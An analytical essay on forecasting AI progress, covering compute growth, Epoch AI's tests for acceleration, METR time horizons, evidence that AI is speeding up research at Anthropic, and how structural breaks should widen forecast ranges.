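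Forecasts that multiply compute growth by a fixed rate of improvement in methods can be wrong if part of that improvement comes from compute growth, because a slowdown in compute growth would then slow the improvement too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that improvements that don't depend on scale amounted to only about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate is that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months.

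*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress in language models to compute. Compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But developers' own techniques can differ in efficiency by up to 61-fold, so large gains may still be possible without more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust a constant yearly rate, but their figures depend on a long extrapolation. They trained networks with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and extended the curves to far larger runs. Better settings for the old LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their account leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

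*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small models. The slow progress at small scale would then reflect researchers' priorities, and it could speed up if a shortage of compute changed them.

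### How far the drivers can go

When a trend is the product of several drivers, a forecaster can extend it only for as long as each driver can keep up its growth, unless another speeds up to compensate. It also matters whether one driver depends on another, as training methods seem to depend on compute. The same test applies to a sum, such as the world's AI compute, which is what the leading developers use plus what everyone else uses. The leaders' use can grow faster than the total only until it makes up nearly all of it.

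According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If two companies with a 20% share quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

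The *International AI Safety Report* notes that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs could use about 3,000 times as much by 2030. The individual drivers suggest a lower figure. Five years of improvement in performance per dollar at the current rate would give a factor of about 7. Longer runs might add a factor of 1.5 before reaching their limit. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which would multiply spending by 14 over the same period. Together these factors would increase compute about 160-fold. If the leading developers also quadrupled their share of the world's AI compute and devoted the same part of it to their largest runs, the increase would be about 630-fold, a fifth of what the simple trend gives.

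Even the lower figure assumes a great deal. If AI capital spending is about $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year, it will exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of current annual world output. Investors and AI's own earnings may fund some of that growth, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But Epoch AI concludes that once the leaders run out of spare capacity, compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. A forecaster who used the compute trend to predict explosive economic growth would then be assuming the growth they were trying to predict.

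## Trends in AI capability before and after reasoning models

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no clear acceleration. If the models began to improve faster during those years, something else probably changed. One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A forecaster who fits a single trend line to models from before and after that date may be combining two periods with different growth rates.

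### Two ways to score a model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can share a scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

The other common measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. One version of its method fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success, p, to human time, t:

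log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as about four minutes. Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

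The growth equation that economic historians use doesn't suit the ECI, because percentage growth in the ECI depends on an arbitrary zero point. A rise from 130 to 143 is 10%, but if Epoch AI added 100 to every score, which would change nothing about the models, the same rise would be less than 6%. The scale exponent B therefore has no meaning for the ECI. A forecaster can only ask whether the score rises in a straight line, bends or curves upwards.

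### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compares eight curves that give the score y as a function of t, the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula for y | Pace of progress |
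|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | can differ between the two groups |
| Bent line | one line, or two that meet at a bend | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
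| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already a logarithm here, the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI judged the curves by out-of-sample tests. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this through the data. For the other measures, the first cutoff fell between January 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors up to six months ahead, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with a short record.

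It also repeated the comparison on four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a new record, and another only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score each day, and one smoothed the steps between record-setting models so that frequent releases wouldn't look like fast progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models jumped to a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

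The WeirdML result may mean the acceleration is narrower than the other measures suggest. Developers have concentrated their recent training on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and those subjects dominate the three measures that sped up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers haven't concentrated on that kind of task. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break.

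### Why the accelerating curves are hard to tell apart

Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split. Epoch AI tested how robust the ranking was by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as a plausible alternative, and for each of the three measures more than one accelerating curve did well. Epoch AI therefore concludes that progress sped up but doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

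Three years of scores can be too short a record to distinguish a single change in growth rate from steady acceleration. Suppose a score rises by 8 points a year for eighteen months, then by 16 points a year for another eighteen. A quadratic fitted to those three years typically misses the true path by 0.4 points and never by more than about 1.1. The uncertainty in real scores is larger than that. For example, Epoch AI gives a range of 144 to 149 for OpenAI's o3.

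The forecasts soon diverge, however. The quadratic is 3 points above the bent line six months after the data end, 7 points above it after a year, and 18 points above it after two years. The two-year gap is more than a year's progress at the faster rate. A test of six-month predictions can hardly distinguish these curves, although they imply very different capabilities after two years.

The test windows also overlap, so one surprising model can affect many of the scores. The choice of split was also partly based on hindsight. Epoch AI already knew that progress had been faster since about the time reasoning models appeared, so the split's success is less surprising, as it would be for a break date picked from a graph.

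### When progress sped up

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have started when they arrived. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025 dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. The first date is five months before the release of o1-preview, and the second is a month after it.

An analyst on the forum LessWrong tested how much the date of the break in the time-horizon trend depends on particular models. The analyst fitted a bent line to METR's record-setting models, then refitted it thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break fell in late April 2024, and 95% of the breaks came before the middle of May. That median is six months earlier than the break Epoch AI found in nearly the same data, and it falls before anyone had released a reasoning model.

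The early date is weaker evidence against reasoning models than it seems, because a bent line can't jump. Suppose a score rises at m₁ points a year, then jumps by J points and rises at m₂ points a year from there. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one before the jump, by:

J / (m₂ − m₁) years

If a score rose by 8 points a year, jumped by 4 points in September 2024, and then rose by 16 points a year, the trend lines from before and after the jump would cross in March 2024. A model that fits two connected straight lines to the data would tend to put the break near March, even though nothing happened then. Epoch AI found a jump when reasoning models arrived, so a break in April 2024 is compatible with reasoning models as the cause.

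But the record score also rose quickly at one point before o1-preview. In Epoch AI's scores, it rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Two models that aren't reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then raised it by 5 points in about six weeks. The slow year may partly reflect an error in GPT-4's score, which has a range of 115 to 133. If GPT-4's true score was well below the estimate of 126, progress before the break was faster than it looks, and the break was smaller.

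### What arrived with reasoning

Epoch AI warns that reasoning models can't be cleanly distinguished from other models, because several changes came within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. They also let models do more computation while answering, known as inference compute, and models began to write out their reasoning.

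A single trend line fitted to the reasoning models combines the effects of reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning, but these effects could grow at different rates in the future. Gains from reinforcement learning might slow once it takes up a large share of the compute budget, as language models' compute growth slowed after they caught up with the largest models in other fields. Gains from inference compute depend on how much users will pay for each answer. Written reasoning may have been mostly a one-off improvement, which would explain the jump in capability better than it would explain the faster trend that followed.

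Researchers could separate some of these effects by running one trained model with different amounts of computation per answer. Training stays the same, so any gain must come from the extra computation. The contribution of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate from public data. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering in mid-2024, and some observers guessed that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning but without long written reasoning. If so, this use of reinforcement learning came before the first reasoning model, and the acceleration could have begun before it too.

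The agreement among Epoch AI's measures is also weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be. The ECI and the mathematics index both draw on mathematics tests such as FrontierMath, and all the measures score many of the same models. If developers trained a few models especially hard on checkable problems, those models would raise every measure at about the same time. WeirdML would benefit less from such training, so it is a useful check despite its short record.

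### How the choice of scale can make a break

Even a clear break in a chart may come from its vertical scale. If a model's ability rises steadily by one point a year, but the time horizon doubles with each of the first two points and quadruples with each point after that, a chart of the time horizon will show a break after the second year.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
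| 1 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 64 minutes |

On the usual logarithmic chart, the time horizon starts growing twice as fast in year 2, but a chart of ability shows no change in trend. Whether progress sped up depends on which quantity the forecaster cares about and on whether the conversion between time horizon and ability will stay the same.

Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to see how a task's difficulty for models changes with the time it takes people. They fitted a curve that could bend where the data supported it, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look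 equal on METR's chart.

The correction matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. This group includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the correction changes the measured pace of progress just before the suspected break. For instance, an increase in measured horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may represent very little progress. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% ranges.

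Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them to minutes. After they stretched and shifted these estimates to match METR's scale, the results were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on these tasks quite closely, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in the same way beyond that.

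Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. In the original analysis, METR treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and used estimates for tasks without enough successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart but does not change its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which may be the case if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

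### METR's longer tasks

METR's tasks have changed along with the models. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test suite and removed some flawed ones. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. Growth therefore looked about a quarter faster with the new suite, though the two trends used slightly different sets of models.

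The estimated doubling time also depends on which years are included. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures suggest acceleration, but each yearly rate is based on a handful of models.

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, so the suite could no longer measure them precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly sixteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling. A single estimate this uncertain can't show whether a model is ahead of or behind the trend.

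METR responded in November 2026 with another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

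The new doubling time is about 110 days, compared with 131 in January. Replacing the suite in January changed the growth estimate by more than this, and the two figures may not cover the same years. The new figure therefore confirms that fast exponential growth has continued, but it is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

The update also shows that progress is uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like this, where nobody can quickly check the result. The trend for checkable tasks may not hold for tasks that require judgement.

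### A possible second break at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a newer break comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, staffing, training compute and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

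METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

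When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Under the first explanation, the break would be partly a measurement error.

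METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI doing research and development, but it thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence for the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9-fold estimate but can do little to check the 80% figure.

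There is a rough way to check whether such an effect is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If compute grows at the same rate as before, methods have to supply all of the increase:

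speed-up in methods = 2 + (compute's share of progress / methods' share)

Methods must improve three times as fast if they and compute contributed equally at first, or 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, since AI may not explain the whole acceleration. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.

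That estimate applies to the start of the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost from AI must keep growing to hold progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that the required boost is now about 10 times, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because people can easily misjudge how much faster they work, and different assumptions about compute would change Cotra's estimate considerably.

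### Other readings of the same scores

A one-time jump could account for some of the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit such a jump at Claude Mythos, the company's largest model family, with no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes this explanation harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

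dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The difference matters to a forecaster because a jump raises every later score by the same amount, whereas a steeper trend adds more each year. Some of the unreleased models may also be early or alternative versions of public ones, in which case they add less new information than their number suggests.

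The blogger nostalgebraist questions the cause of the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that began in 2024. The record ECI score started rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. So each company may have sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. The industry-wide rate has not doubled twice.

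This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's smaller estimate for all developers. It also shows why pooling companies can mislead. The record score comes from the leading company, so its slope can change when another company takes the lead, much as the total in Hanson's sum of exponentials speeds up when a faster term overtakes a slower one. A forecaster who fits each company separately can see whether and when each one sped up. However, the two breaks could have had different causes despite their similar size, since AI was a much better research assistant by late 2025 than in 2024.

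OpenAI's own data have prompted a similar dispute. In late November METR examined how well OpenAI's models predict text, which they learn to do in pretraining, and found a bend in the trend around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the starting assumption should be an ordinary explanation: OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. On this account OpenAI is catching up, and progress should slow again when the backlog runs out.

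### How forecasters used the estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's report in its November update. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Taking 80% of METR's 90% acceleration gives about the same number. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November.

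Their main question is when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the change in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
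| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations in their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the five methods use data from Anthropic, and some use METR's estimate directly, so their similar dates are not independent forecasts. The first method assumes that the recent fast rate of progress will last, but not that progress will accelerate further. If that rate includes a one-off jump, its date is too early.

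The last method starts from simulations with many different assumptions and keeps only those that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This is a sensible way to update a model if the observation is accurate, but here the observation is uncertain, and the remaining simulations are ones the forecasters had recently thought very unlikely. The median also moves later when they keep only simulations that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

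### Evidence from real work

Company data on everyday research suggest less dramatic progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and got 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam used the scores of each company's own models.

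The size of the gap depends strongly on the success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is therefore probably a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks, which is still a large gap but far smaller than 133 times.

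One objection Naam discusses is that tasks nobody could complete as set especially affect high success rates. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, it has to complete all of the rest. METR checks that people can do the benchmark tasks, so fewer of those are impossible, and part of Naam's ratio may reflect how each organisation chose its tasks.

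The trend depends more on whether the gap between real and benchmark horizons grows than on how large it is. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, both would double equally often. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index, not measured directly. Still, the finding is a good reason to check METR's doubling time on research work before applying it there.

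Evidence from Google DeepMind also counts against a general acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

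The company's position has since become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could contribute a lot without accelerating progress if it only made up for ideas getting harder to find. So the interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, but it weakens that report as evidence that AI has little effect.

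### What would reveal a new driver

The simplest test is to wait for new models. dprkay reports a recent AECI trend of about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier trend of about 15. If October 2025 brought only a jump, later scores should rise by about 15 points a year from the new level. If the faster trend continues, Anthropic's scores after six months should be about 7 points higher than they would be after only a jump, which is more than the usual error in a score. Forecasters should fix the date of the break and both predictions now, so that they can't adjust either to suit the results.

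To rule out a change of measurement, METR could run the same set of old and new models on both task suites. An acceleration that appears only on the new suite would probably come from the tasks. Researchers could also plot estimated ability next to the time horizon. If only the time horizon accelerates, the conversion from ability to minutes is the likely cause.

Comparing companies could help show whether AI assistance with research or the delayed arrival of reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models already accelerated when it introduced reasoning training, so nostalgebraist's explanation does not predict a second acceleration there. If AI assistance is the main driver, OpenAI and Google should speed up as their assistants approach Anthropic's, even if their training methods stay the same. The timing of each company's acceleration should then depend on how much AI labour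 it uses rather than when it began training reasoning models.

Companies would also have to publish how much compute they used for training and experiments. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, progress should follow the recent increase in training and slow when that increase ends. If AI labour is responsible, methods should keep improving faster than they used to at any given level of compute. Steady progress at twice the old pace wouldn't be enough to show which explanation is right, since Cotra's calculation shows that a growing boost from AI could produce it too.

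The judgement tasks in METR's new suite can test how general the change is. Developers can't easily use automatic checks to train models on these tasks, so better reinforcement learning alone should raise scores on them less than on coding or mathematics. If these scores also start rising faster as AI takes over more of the research, the case for a new cause would be much stronger.

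## How possible breaks should change a forecast

Forecasters usually have to make two decisions before they know whether AI progress has a new driver. They must decide how much old data to use when estimating today's growth rate, and how much to widen a forecast because growth may change again. Both decisions are easiest to work out with growth measured in doublings a year. For example, a quantity growing by two doublings a year quadruples annually.

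### Whether to keep the older data

Suppose growth averaged g₁ doublings a year for n₁ years, then g₂ for the n₂ years since a break. Random shocks with a standard deviation of σ push each year's growth up or down. The forecaster wants to know g₂.

An average of only the years since the break is right on average, and its mean squared error is σ²/n₂. An average of all the years contains less noise, but the old growth rate biases it. Its mean squared error is the noise plus the square of the bias:

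σ²/(n₁ + n₂) + [n₁ × (g₂ − g₁) / (n₁ + n₂)]²

This is smaller than σ²/n₂, so that pooling gives the better estimate, only if:

(g₂ − g₁)² < σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

If σ is 0.5 doublings and the data cover four years before the break and two years after it, the right-hand side is 0.1875, and its square root is about 0.43. The forecaster then does better by dropping the first four years if the two growth rates differ by more than 0.43 doublings a year.

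That limit is also the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they declare a break, but older data make a pooled estimate worse once the true difference exceeds one. Pooling can therefore do harm even when the break is too small to detect reliably.

The rule depends on the true difference, but a forecaster has only an estimate of it. If there was no break, noise would still push the estimated difference past the limit about a third of the time. One correction is to subtract the expected noise, 0.1875, from the square of the estimated difference before applying the rule. The estimated difference then has to reach about 0.61 doublings a year before the forecaster drops the old data.

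A forecaster can also keep the old data but give them less weight. If w is the weight on the average from before the break, the value that minimises the error is:

w = (σ²/n₂) / [(g₂ − g₁)² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂]

The table continues the example. Errors are root mean squares, in doublings a year.

| True difference in growth | Error, recent years only | Error, all years equally | Best weight on the older average | Error with that weight |
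|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 11% | 0.33 |

Weighting all years equally is risky, because the error doubles if the difference is 1 instead of 0.43. Any fixed weight on the old data produces a large error if the break is large enough, but a small weight does little harm at the sizes in the table. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, extend this idea to general regressions. They keep every observation but let the weights differ between regimes, which lowered the forecast error in their simulations.

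*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves similar results for regression models. Data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the series has become noisier. The last condition matters for AI because METR's time horizons are much less precise for the latest models than for earlier ones. But if the old data were much noisier than the new, they may be useless.

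In practice nobody knows the size of a break, and often nobody knows its date, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying many starting dates. A forecaster can hold back the latest observations and use the starting date that would have predicted them best. This may work well after a large and obvious break. After a smaller break, they expect better results from averaging the forecasts from all the starting dates, either equally or with more weight on those that predicted well. They also advise having at least two or three observations for every parameter, which rules out fitting a three-parameter hyperbola to four or five AI models.

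### How future breaks widen a forecast

All of this assumes that growth will not change again before the forecast date. To relax that assumption, we can consider a forecast, h years ahead, of a quantity that has grown for T years at a steady underlying rate, with yearly noise σ as before.

A forecast can be wrong even without a break. Each future year adds an independent random shock with variance σ², so the shocks over h years have a total variance of σ²h. The growth rate is also uncertain, because an estimate from T years of data has a variance of σ²/T. An error in that rate recurs in every future year, so over h years it adds σ²h²/T to the variance of the forecast error.

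Now let breaks arrive at random, λ of them a year on average. Each one changes the growth rate by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and the change lasts. A break u years from now has h − u years left in which to act, so it shifts the final level by h − u times the change in growth. To get the variance from all possible breaks, square that time, multiply by λτ² and add up over every date from now to h. The result is λτ²h³/3, so the total is:

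variance = σ²h + σ²h²/T + λτ²h³/3

The cube matters because a longer forecast leaves more time both for breaks to happen and for each one to take effect. For example, suppose σ is 0.5, T is 6 years, λ is 0.2 (one break every five years), and a typical break changes the growth rate by one doubling a year.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation without breaks | Standard deviation with breaks | Share of variance due to breaks |
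|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 doublings | 0.60 | 19% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3.26 | 78% |

Ignoring possible breaks makes very little difference to a one-year forecast. After about two and a quarter years, breaks account for more than half of the variance. At five years, one standard deviation is a factor of nearly ten in either direction, compared with less than three without breaks. A method that does well in six-month tests, such as those Epoch AI used to compare its curves, may therefore give ranges that are far too narrow for a five-year forecast.

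A standard deviation also describes this kind of forecast poorly. The example has a 55% chance of no break within three years, in which case the narrow range is right. In the other 45% of cases, the errors can be very large. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.71 is therefore too wide in the middle and too thin in the tails. If the changes in growth are normally distributed, the probability of a forecast error larger than three standard deviations is about 1.6%, roughly six times what it would be if the forecast errors were normally distributed. Simulating the breaks and reporting percentiles is better than adding and subtracting multiples of 1.71.

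The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows σ, that one year's shock says nothing about the next, and that today's level is exact. Its most doubtful assumption is that breaks will happen in the future but none happened during the T years of data. If breaks arrived at the same rate in the past and nobody noticed them, the average growth rate is partly out of date, which adds λτ²T/3 to its variance. More years of data reduce the noise but increase this new error, so the total is smallest when:

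T = √(3σ² / λτ²)

With the values above, that is just under two years. If small breaks are that common, a forecaster with six years of data should base the growth rate mostly on the last two. Even then, the standard deviation at three years is about 2.2 doublings, not 1.71.

### How far past technology forecasts missed

The best source of values for σ, λ and τ in these formulas is the record of earlier forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to acrylic fibre and beer. For each past date, they averaged the preceding five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extended that average for up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

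Technologies differ in growth rate and noise, but once Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated noise, the errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way for all of them. The squared errors increased roughly in proportion to h + h²/T, as in the formula that assumes no breaks. If large breaks had been common, the errors at long horizons should have grown faster.

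Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but their data contained some, so their forecast errors include the effect of breaks. They conclude that such breaks are not so large or frequent as to make forecasting impossible. Their forecasts also improved as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window they recommend. If the best window is at least 16 years, the formula for T implies that λτ² is at most about 1% of σ², compared with 80% in the example above. The example therefore greatly exaggerates the risk of a break for ordinary technologies.

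We have reason to expect larger errors in AI forecasts than Farmer and Lafond found. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would fail this test, so the errors for the remaining 53 are probably too small. Also, fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough to test windows of more than 16 years.

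Their data also show that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, which made squared errors about twice as large as they would have been with independent shocks. With the persistence that best fits their errors, the standard deviation at three years in the example rises from 1.06 to about 1.32 doublings, before any allowance for breaks. A forecaster who has to estimate σ from six years of data also needs wider ranges, because the estimate may be too low. The forecast itself doesn't change, but its squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise, is about two-thirds larger on average.

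A σ of 0.5 is reasonable for a technology similar to computer hardware, where the yearly noise was about 0.35 doublings for transistors, 0.46 for hard disks and 0.55 for memory chips. But technologies that improved faster were also noisier. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies gives about 0.8 doublings of noise for one that improves by one doubling a year. METR's time horizon has recently grown by more than three doublings a year, faster than anything in the sample, so its noise could be much larger than 0.5.

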